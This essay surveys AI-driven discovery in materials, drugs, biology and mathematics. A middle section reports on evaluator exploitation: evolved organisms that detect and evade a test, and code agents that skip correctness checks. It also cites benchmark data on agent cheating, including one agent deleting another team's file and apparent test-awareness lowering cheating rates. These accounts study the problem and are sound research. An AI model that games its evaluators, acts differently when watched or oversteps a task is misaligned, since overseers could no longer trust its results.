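Materials researchers often use two surrogates in a row. A neural network estimates a crystal's energy almost instantly. Researchers then check the promising cases with density functional theory, a slower calculation based on quantum mechanics. The final test is to make the crystal in a furnace.

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, a DeepMind system that searches for stable crystals. A crystal counts as stable if its elements can't lower their energy by rearranging into a mixture of other known compounds. In each round, a neural network selected candidate structures, and the researchers tested them with quantum calculations and trained the network on the results. Fewer than 6% of the selected structures passed the test at first, but more than 80% did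 by the end. The search found 381,000 new crystals that are stable according to the calculations, compared with about 48,000 known before.

The 80% figure measures how often the predictions agreed with the quantum calculation, not how often the compounds could be made. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, which is reassuring but covers about 0.2% of the total. The materials scientists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) reviewed the predictions in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. They objected to calling the predictions "materials" when nobody had shown that they had any use.

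*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that tried to make predicted compounds. A program proposed recipes based on published ones, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and took X-ray measurements. Other software used the X-ray patterns to identify what had formed. If too little of the target appeared, the system used its results so far to choose another recipe. The paper reports that the lab made 41 of the 58 targets it tried over 17 days.

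In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. The main problem was disorder, which the predictions did not account for. A predicted crystal might put iron and magnesium in separate, fixed positions, while in the real product the two metals mix at random across both. The mixed version may be a compound chemists have known for decades, and the two versions can produce very similar X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues think disorder explains about two-thirds of the claimed successes.

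Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, replied that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data more carefully. The robots made real samples without constant supervision. But the automatic X-ray analysis was a surrogate for an expert's, and it was weakest where the claim of novelty depended on it, so running the furnaces faster would have produced more misidentified compounds.

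### Rentosertib

Drugs for people take the longest to test. Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine developed it, using AI both to pick the protein to block, called TNIK, and to design the molecule. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, report that it took about 18 months to go from looking for a target to choosing a candidate drug. The company chose the candidate in 2021, and most of the time since then has gone into testing it.

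*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reported the drug's first results in patients with the disease. In this Phase 2a trial, 71 patients in China received one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients on the highest daily dose and fell by an average of 20.3 ml in the 17 on placebo.

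That difference is promising, but the groups were small. The published margins of error imply a 95% range of about −10 to 250 ml for the difference, so chance could still explain it. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years.

A Phase 3 trial of rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis began in September 2026. Insilico Medicine (2026) calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. According to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, the trial will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients at 47 centres over 52 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors will know who receives which. The main measure is the yearly decline in forced vital capacity. Even the first patient won't finish until September 2027, more than six years after the AI-designed molecule became a candidate drug.

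Judging whether AI improves a drug's odds of success requires results from many drugs. Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) counted trial outcomes in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* Of 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 succeeded, a better rate than the industry's historical average. In Phase 2, which tests whether a drug has the intended effect on the disease, four of ten succeeded, which is about average. These samples are small, and companies may have chosen easier targets. Still, the pattern makes sense if surrogates are good at predicting how a molecule behaves in the body but not whether blocking a particular protein will treat the disease.

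### Sparse, late and noisy feedback

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where a system can often check a candidate as soon as it has generated it, at negligible cost. Biomedical tests are slow, costly and only partly informative, and the paper argues that AI systems will have to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback.

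Laboratory tests produce too few results for a system to learn by trial and error on the scale that worked for games. AlphaZero learned chess from 44 million games. A laboratory running 100 experiments a week would need about 8,500 years to collect as many results. A system for biology therefore has to start with much more knowledge, from published papers or archived measurements such as those used to train AlphaFold.

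Slow tests limit how often a system can use what it learns. A laboratory might test 1,000 compounds at once, but if results take a month, it can revise its ideas only 12 times a year. Running the same 1,000 tests in small batches, one after another, would allow more revisions but take longer.

Laboratory tests are noisy, so a positive result may be wrong. Suppose a test gives the right answer 90% of the time, and the chemist applies it to the shortlist in the earlier example, where 8.3% of the compounds are active. More than half of the positive results will be false. If the chemist repeats the test on every positive and the errors are independent, about 88% of the compounds that pass twice will be active. But each repeat uses a test that could have gone to a new compound. A proof checker hardly ever has this problem, because it gives the same result every time.

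Failures can also be hard to interpret. If a drug doesn't help patients, it may have targeted the wrong protein, the dose may have been too low, or the patients' disease may have been too advanced. The score alone gives researchers little help in deciding which explanation to test next.

### Systems that plan the next experiment

*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes a Google system that takes a research goal from a scientist and returns hypotheses and experimental plans. Several copies of a language model propose ideas, criticise them, and compare them in simulated debates. The system ranks the ideas by their debate results, as chess players are ranked by their games, and revises the best. The debates substitute for experiments and are only as reliable as the model's judgement.

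The co-scientist's most striking result was an explanation of how certain pieces of bacterial DNA spread between unrelated species. A team at Imperial College London had found, after years of work, that the DNA gets into new hosts by using tails from different viruses, but it hadn't yet published the full answer. Given a description of the problem, the co-scientist ranked the same explanation first after two days. New Scientist later reported that the team had published an important part of the answer in 2023, and that the system had received that paper. The system's final inference was still correct, but it was a much smaller step than early accounts suggested.

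In *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested some of the system's other proposals on small lumps of lab-grown human liver tissue. The system had recommended three kinds of drug target, and drugs for two of them reduced scarring. Drugs for the two targets that a human expert had chosen did not. Five choices are far too few to show that the system has better judgement, but the test did compare it with an expert on the same task.

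The co-scientist stops after making proposals. Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, also analyses the results and chooses what to do next. In *Robin* (2025), Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues asked it to find treatments for the dry form of macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It proposed helping certain cells in the eye to clear away debris, and suggested drugs to test. People ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the data, proposed a follow-up to find out how one successful drug worked, and suggested more drugs. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. The experiments confirmed its effect only in cells, not in patients.

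Fully automatic loops work best where the experiment is small and standard. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. Robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and GPT-5 used the results to plan each new batch. The cost of producing a test protein fell to $422 per gram, 40% below the best previous human result of $698. People set the target and helped to keep the laboratory running. In this part of biology, a robot can run hundreds of tests on a few plates, but the project still had only six rounds of feedback.

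NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, said in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) that the gap between AI's computational abilities and physical laboratory work was still a significant constraint. It also called data a critical bottleneck, partly because scientists mostly collect data to answer their own questions, not to improve models.

### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

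In September 2026 Anthropic announced a finding that is a useful test case because the goal given to Claude was so loose. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's researchers asked Claude to find new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Claude had a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins to search. One agent planned and ran each task, another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. Over 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, the agents collected about 200,000 groups of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

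The finding came from a side investigation. While reading raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria, an agent noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) notes that scientists also first noticed CRISPR as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA.

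Human scientists then did the laboratory work and found that the virus's DNA produces a set of distinct short RNAs from the repeats. They had not shown that the enzyme was active or that it used those RNAs. In early October, Anthropic still described the system's function as unknown.

Biologists disagreed about whether this was a discovery. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called it "genuinely intriguing". MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) points out that the enzyme was already known and only the pattern around it was supposed to be new. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), the biologist Lucas Harrington argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does.

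The pattern may not have been new to everyone either. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published this work but had shared some of it with Claude while using the model to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used the information for training. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. No public evidence settles the matter. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said many researchers knew about these systems.

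If Mestre's account is right, the finding isn't a superhuman discovery, because human experts had already made it. It is still evidence of speed, because the agents needed less than a day to find something worth investigating, though people still didn't know what it did weeks later. It is also a good example of an AI system noticing an anomaly and following it up without specific instructions, which advocates of open-endedness often say such systems need to do. The agents did this while working toward a goal that people had set.

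### Too little novelty, or too few tests?

Progress has been slower in these fields, perhaps because AI systems with fixed goals don't come up with sufficiently new ideas, or because they produce ideas faster than laboratories can test them.

The backlog supports the second explanation. At the A-Lab's pace of 58 targets in 17 days, trying all of GNoME's 381,000 crystals would take about 300 years. Krishnan and colleagues designed 36 million molecules and made 24 of them. Within biology, too, progress has been greater where testing is faster. Robots can test protein mixtures by the thousand, while binders take weeks to test and drugs take years. Anthropic similarly says in its protein design report that most recent AI discoveries came in areas where checking is relatively fast.

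A defender of self-directed novelty can answer that a long list of candidates may contain few ideas. Most of GNoME's crystals might be minor variations on known ones, and a surrogate model trained on past successes will tend to favour similar candidates. The Phase 2 results for AI-discovered drugs also suggest a need for better ideas about what causes disease, not just better molecules. The comparison between fields is weak evidence too, since mathematics and medicine differ in more than the speed of testing.

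These points are reasonable, but they mostly support giving AI systems more freedom in how they pursue a goal. A system can look for a new cause of lung scarring, or investigate an unexpected repeat in viral DNA, while working toward a goal that someone else chose. None of the cases here shows a system failing because it couldn't replace its goal, and the shortage of tests probably explains more of the delay.

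The two explanations also interact, because a shortage of tests can make a shortage of good ideas more of an obstacle. Even the diversity-based search that solves the 20-bit puzzle in seconds could take decades if each test took a week. When tests are that slow, a searcher has to choose them much better, and recognising a promising new question becomes more valuable.

A blind comparison of fixed and self-chosen goals could help show whether the bottleneck is the number of tests or a lack of novelty, if it also varied the number of tests. The same model would get either 100 or 1,000 laboratory tests under each kind of goal, and other laboratories would try to reproduce its findings. If tests are the bottleneck, 1,000 tests should produce many more confirmed findings than 100 under both kinds of goal. If novelty is the bottleneck, extra tests should help very little under fixed goals, and the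 model should find valuable things under self-chosen goals that it misses under fixed ones.

A less expensive version could use existing data from large screens, in which drug companies have already tested millions of compounds. A computer could withhold each result until a system selects that compound for testing. Researchers could then run thousands of simulated projects with different budgets and different amounts of built-in novelty, to measure how much extra tests help and how often a surrogate model misses unfamiliar compounds. The simulations couldn't fully test self-chosen goals, because the archive contains results only from tests that people had already chosen to run.

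## Results that satisfy the evaluator and miss the purpose

Faster tests speed up discovery only if they measure what researchers want. A search that ignores human assumptions can find unexpected answers and, for the same reason, unexpected flaws in the score. These failures are good evidence of where fixed objectives stop being reliable.

### Falling instead of walking

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one, from 1994, Karl Sims bred creatures made of connected blocks and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve legs or snake-like movement, but they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, some of which somersaulted to keep moving. To stop this, he had to let each creature settle before measuring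 its speed.

Another program, GenProg, evolves repairs for faulty software. Researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order. In a third case, an evolved lens system was twice as good as the best published designs and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick.

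Charles Ofria's experiment is more relevant to self-chosen goals, because his digital organisms had no target. They copied themselves, and the faster copiers spread. Ofria wanted to block mutations that sped up copying, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then rose again. The organisms had evolved to detect the test, which always used the same inputs, and to stop copying while it ran. When he randomised the inputs, organisms evolved that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some still passed.

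Lehman and his co-authors picked the best stories from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often this happens. Better tests eventually led GenProg to working repairs, which suggests that the problem was the particular score rather than the use of a score at all.

### Gaps in AlphaEvolve's scoring code

AlphaEvolve, which beat or matched the best known result on most of its 67 problems, also found flaws in the code that scored its results. A post by Terence Tao, reproduced in neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery at scale*, describes a search for polygons in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The first verifier accepted distances that were approximately equal. A search can exploit that tolerance by placing several corners at almost the same point, which makes their distances to any other corner nearly equal.

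Georgiev and colleagues report a similar problem with conditions that must hold everywhere but that a computer tests only at certain points. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the verifier checks it only at multiples of 0.01. The function $\cos(200\pi x)$ equals 1 at every point the verifier checks and −1 halfway between them. A stricter verifier would also account for how steeply the function can change. The slope of this function reaches about 628, which would allow a drop of up to 3.14 between a checked point and the next midpoint, so a value of 1 at the checked points doesn't guarantee that the function stays nonnegative between them.

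When the set-up relied on a cheap language model, AlphaEvolve also exploited that model's unreliable answers. In other cases it drifted towards trivial but technically valid solutions, and the researchers had to design verifiers that steered it away from them.

A score that can reward false solutions does less damage if an exact check follows the search. The search may waste time on these solutions, but the check keeps them from being announced as discoveries. AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication methods all passed such a check.

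### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI had no such safeguard in February 2025, when it presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels (small programs that run on graphics processors). According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), the company claimed that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the usual versions in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

Outsiders soon tried the code, and one measured a threefold slowdown, as Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* recounts. Another found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluator and, in some cases, avoided the correctness check. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company confirmed the flaw, said it had strengthened its tests, and apologised. It also promised to revise its paper.

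Optimising code for speed is risky because a program can gain a large speed-up by skipping the calculation, if the correctness test doesn't catch it. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists such false speed-ups, including programs that contain a new kernel but never run it, and gives guidance on checking whether a claimed speed-up makes sense. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* holds back a set of realistic tasks to reveal when an agent has raised its score without improving the code.

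Flawed tests are common. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five sets of tests for AI agents and found that leading models given only the task description could cheat on 323 of them, or 16%. The paper's remedy uses the same skill at finding exploits to improve the tests, alternating between searching for exploits and making repairs.

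### Correct answers to the wrong question

A proof checker such as Lean has no numerical tolerance to exploit, but it can only check the statement it is given. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $x^n+y^n=z^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. If someone leaves out the word "positive", then $x=0$ and $y=z=1$ disprove the misstated version, and Lean would accept the disproof.

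Paul Erdős's problems are prone to such slips because people have gathered them from scattered papers and talks. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a proof by Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic. When the proof appeared, the wording on the problem website was vague and nobody was sure what Erdős had meant, so a valid proof alone didn't settle whether the problem was solved. Mathematicians eventually accepted that AI had resolved it. In a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke mention correcting a misprint in Erdős Problem #1041.

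An answer can also be correct and complete without being new. *From Solvers to Research* describes an AI screening of 700 Erdős conjectures listed as open. Experts judged that the system had dealt with 13, but for eight of those it had found a solution already in the literature. Sawhney and Sellke explain that "open" on the list roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and found none. One solution they found was in a paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

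A count of new solutions can be misleading. Adamczewski and Bloom note that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure and required only simple changes to known techniques, although a few, such as the unit distance conjecture, were important.

### Over-optimising a surrogate

The searches for drugs and materials relied on surrogates, which can mislead a search even when nobody has made an identifiable mistake. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true one. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by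 the large model, used them to select answers, and scored those answers with the large model.

In the simplest method, the language model writes $n$ answers and the surrogate picks its favourite. Let $d$ measure how far this selection moves the answers from the model's usual ones, with $d^2=\ln n-(n-1)/n$. Counting the starting level as zero, the true score follows

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d).$$

$\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the surrogate's errors cancel it. The true score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The table uses $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ to keep the arithmetic simple.

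| Answers to choose from (approximate) | $d$ | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | 2 | 1 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The surrogate's score rises all the way down the table, but in this example the answer it scores highest out of 24 million is no better than one picked at random. Gao and his co-authors found the formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the curve has a slightly different formula but also rises and then falls.

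Ordinary random error wouldn't produce this curve. If the surrogate's score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread, then on average half of any gain in the measured score is a gain in the true score, however hard the search selects. For the true score to fall, the errors must follow a different pattern, for example by being larger among the most extreme candidates.

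Larger surrogates and more training data gave better results. Surrogates trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A penalty for straying far from the original answers didn't help beyond making the search stop earlier. The experiment's main weakness is that its "true" score also came from a model, so it doesn't directly measure how far the answers departed from what people want.

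Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model, and found that a formula of the same form fitted the results. Models had learned to favour long answers, but correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that earlier studies mostly took the surrogate as given and did not examine how much optimisation a particular set of data can support, which a laboratory would need to know before trusting a surrogate's ranking.

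A chemist who generates millions of molecules and keeps the ones the surrogate scores highest is using the same selection method. The numbers from language models don't apply to chemistry, but the curve is a good reason to run real tests during the search and to be suspicious of the top-scoring molecules in a long list. With an exact evaluator, the measured score and the true score are the same, so extra search can't make the best result worse.

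### How often current agents cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published data on how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives more of the results and defines cheating to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its point, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

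| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, although every model was tested on the same scenarios. So a flawed evaluator doesn't make cheating inevitable, and how developers train a model probably matters a lot. The exact ranking is less certain, since the uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

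Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on one task, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version. peralice calls these results very tentative, but they raise the possibility that some low cheating rates reflect a model's ability to recognise a test, much as Ofria's organisms did. Earlier in the year, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

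Cheating can spread when agents share their work, as they do in many discovery systems. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had earlier seen an empty record. An archive of earlier attempts can therefore spread cheating as well as help agents find better solutions, and marking the bad entries may not be enough to prevent the cheating.

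### Why choosing goals doesn't remove the problem

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) observes that systems like AlphaEvolve can do science only in domains that have evaluators. These failures show that the range of suitable domains is narrower still, since an evaluator that is fast but only roughly right can support a limited amount of search before the results get worse. This favours mathematics over medicine, even if both had equally fast tests.

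But a system that picks its own goals still has to tell good results from bad ones. Novelty search had no target destination, and in the maze without outer walls it collected robots that had wandered into empty space. The solver in *Survive or Collapse* that was rewarded when its answers agreed with each other settled on the same wrong answers. Self-chosen goals also make failures harder to recognise. Sims could call his falling towers a failure because he had wanted creatures that walked, but a system free to choose its goals could adopt falling as its goal.

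Defenders of self-directed novelty can reasonably reply that a system able to question its goals might notice that a 20-metre lens is absurd and change the specification, as a person would. But to notice this, the system would need to know what lenses are for, and a system with a fixed objective could use the same knowledge to report the flaw and leave the correction to people. Allowing a system to rewrite its own score could get the flaw corrected faster, but the system could also make the score easier to satisfy.

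Exploits are occasionally useful in themselves. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and some of it got perfect scores by creating forces so large that the simulator recorded them as zero. This was useless for landing aircraft, but it led to work on using evolution to find bugs in software. Feldt's program had no way to detect that value. A program that chose its own goals might have followed up the bug, but only if it could distinguish useful exploits from the many useless ones.

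## Who supplied the problem and the evaluator

Karl Sims could tell that his falling towers were a failure because he knew what he had wanted. Someone also had to decide what the successful searches were for. The fourth version of the claim about self-chosen goals is that someone must choose the problems and a system with a fixed objective can't. One way to test this is to see who did which part of the work in well-known cases.

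### Six cases compared

| Case | Who chose the problem | Who wrote the evaluator | Human material at the start | Who recognised that the result mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | DeepMind, from games people already played | Generations of players wrote the rules; DeepMind decided how to score very long games | The rules, but no human games | Professional players |
| AlphaFold | Biologists, over 50 years ago | DeepMind wrote the training score; experimenters measured the structures | The Protein Data Bank and databases of sequences | Contest assessors and biologists |
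| FunSearch | Researchers, mostly from known open problems | The researchers | A program skeleton and a language model trained on human text and code | The researchers |
| AlphaEvolve | Mathematicians and Google's engineers | The same people | A starting program, a language model and sometimes expert hints | Mathematicians and engineers |
| October 2026 mathematics release | Mathematicians posed the problems; OpenAI selected about 4,000 | Lean's developers, for the formal proofs; human readers must judge the rest | The literature the model had learned from | Mathematicians, with some ranking by AI models |
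| Rentosertib | Insilico chose the disease; its AI helped to pick the protein | Insilico built the surrogates; the trials use a standard measure of lung function | Biological data and published research | Insilico and doctors, with the last trial still running |

People chose the main problem in all six cases, so the table can't show whether the results would have been different if a machine had chosen it.

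Rentosertib comes closest to an exception. Picking the protein to block was a real scientific decision, and a wrong choice would probably make the drug fail, but Insilico had already decided to treat lung scarring.

The history of the October release is the least complete. OpenAI's announcement didn't include how it chose the 4,000 problems, and Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. Outsiders therefore can't check how much the other prompts helped. A prompt can contain much more than the problem, such as the Nikodym hint given to AlphaEvolve.

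One result in the release suggests that the model may also have chosen some intermediate problems itself. The model proved that no procedure can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new theorems from the same release. If the model formulated those theorems because the main proof needed them, it was choosing problems in a limited sense, but OpenAI may have posed them separately.

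### How DeepMind picks its problems

In the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis lists what he looks for in a problem. The space of possible answers should be too large to search exhaustively. There should be enough data to learn the structure of that space, or a simulator that can generate more. There should also be a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. Among the problems that qualify, he prefers those whose solution would open up new branches of research.

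This selection helps explain DeepMind's good record. A question such as "what have we misunderstood about ageing?" has no clear objective, so it is unlikely to appear in a table like this, either as a success or a failure. The cases show what AI can do with well-chosen problems, and the people who chose those problems deserve part of the credit.

Hassabis prefers problems that open up new research, but nobody knows how to fully automate the judgement of which problems will do so. Choosing problems to test AI also depends on human judgement. Epoch AI relied on mathematicians' opinions to sort open problems by significance, according to its *About FrontierMath*. It also calls Bloom's selection of 68 Erdős conjectures "highly subjective".

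### Is finding a problem harder than solving it?

Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld wrote in *The Evolution of Physics* (1938) that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it, since the solution may need only mathematical or experimental skill. One of their examples was Galileo, who saw that one could try to measure the speed of light but didn't manage to do it.

In the best-known experiment on the subject, described in *The Creative Vision* (1976), Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi showed 31 art students 27 objects and asked each student to arrange some of them and draw a still life. Some students quickly settled on a few objects, while others handled many, examined them closely and kept changing their minds about the arrangement. Experts tended to rate the second group's drawings as more original, and those students also tended to be more successful as artists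 several years later.

With 31 students and no random assignment, the study can't establish that exploring the problem caused the success. Students who cared more about art might have explored more and also persisted longer in a difficult career. Findings about drawing also may not apply to physics. The researchers assigned the students to make a drawing but let them decide what to draw, so the study supports giving a searcher freedom to formulate questions within a goal that someone else has set.

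Hassabis agrees with Einstein and Infeld that asking the right question is the hardest part of science. He says that AI systems lack true creativity, and that posing something like the Riemann hypothesis would be much harder for them than solving a difficult problem. Later in the year, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, while no conjecture from an AI has anything like its standing. This fits Hassabis's view but is weak evidence for it, because a conjecture usually needs years of other people's work before anyone can tell how important it is, and Riemann stated his in 1859.

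### Inventing Go and rediscovering relativity

Hassabis and Manyika discussed two possible tests of this kind of creativity. One is whether an AI could invent a game as elegant as Go, instead of a new strategy for playing it. The other is whether a system trained only on material from before 1910 could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis said AI clearly could not pass the relativity test yet.

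A system could pass the game test while working towards a fixed objective. For example, its designers could have it search for games with short rules in which players keep improving for a long time, and use programs like AlphaZero to learn each candidate game. But people would have written that objective, and human players would still need years to decide whether the game was elegant.

The relativity test depends heavily on the prompt. Physicists in 1910 already knew that Newton's gravity fitted badly with special relativity, and that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. If the tester asks for a theory of gravity that fixes both problems, the tester has supplied the question. Asking only for an important advance in physics leaves the system to find a question, but the tester must then be prepared to recognise a good answer that isn't general relativity. If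 the test were run with both prompts, a large gap between the results would suggest that finding the question was the obstacle.

### Two models of progress

Measuring progress by counting solved problems assumes that somebody has already listed the right ones. *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) contrasts two views of how mathematics advances. In the "checklist model", progress consists mainly of solving problems that people designated as major at a fairly recent point in history. In the "generative encounter model", mathematics is open-ended, and its direction depends, at least for now, on human purposes, desires and experience.

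The October release was an enormous advance according to the checklist view, but according to the other view, its importance depends largely on what mathematicians now do with it. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) takes a position similar to the second, calling human understanding the product of mathematical work and theorems and proofs its residue.

The contrast is a little unfair to checklists. Mathematicians put problems on them partly because they expected the solutions to require new ideas, and the lists have changed as the subject has. Kasirzadeh's second model also doesn't support letting machines choose their own goals. If human purposes help determine what counts as progress, a machine that chose problems without regard to those purposes might produce a lot of new mathematics, very little of which would count as progress.

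Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would give people credit only for what standard AI tools can't reproduce. The first indispensable human contribution he lists is choosing the problem. But under his rule, mathematicians would get no credit for that if AI tools learned to choose good problems.

### Systems that propose their own questions

Several systems already choose research questions within a field. The best known is The AI Scientist, from Sakana AI and its university partners. *EurekAgent* (2026) describes it as an attempt to automate research from generating ideas to writing the paper. For the first version, in 2024, people supplied small working machine-learning projects as templates. A language model proposed ways to extend them, rated its own ideas for interest, novelty and feasibility, and searched the literature for similar work. An automated reviewer graded the finished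 papers.

*Eureka* (2026) reports that the second version, from 2025, relies less on human-written templates and explores several lines of experiment at once. The system's creators submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement, and one received scores high enough for acceptance. This is some outside evidence of quality, but people had picked the three papers from a larger batch, workshops accept a far larger share of submissions than main conferences do, and the reviewers judged whole papers, not just the questions behind them.

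*AutoDiscovery* (2025) uses surprise to guide its choice of hypotheses. The idea is to measure how far the evidence changes a language model's beliefs. For a single hypothesis that is either true or false, one can write this as

$$\text{surprise}=\sum_{h\in\{\text{true},\,\text{false}\}}P(h\mid\text{data})\,\log_2\frac{P(h\mid\text{data})}{P(h)}.$$

If the model first gives the hypothesis a 20% chance and the data raise that to 90%, the surprise is about 1.65 bits. A rise from 80% to 90% gives only 0.05 bits. Scoring hypotheses by surprise is a sensible way to avoid confirming the obvious, but a surprising fact can still be trivial. The system also chooses its questions to increase a score that people wrote.

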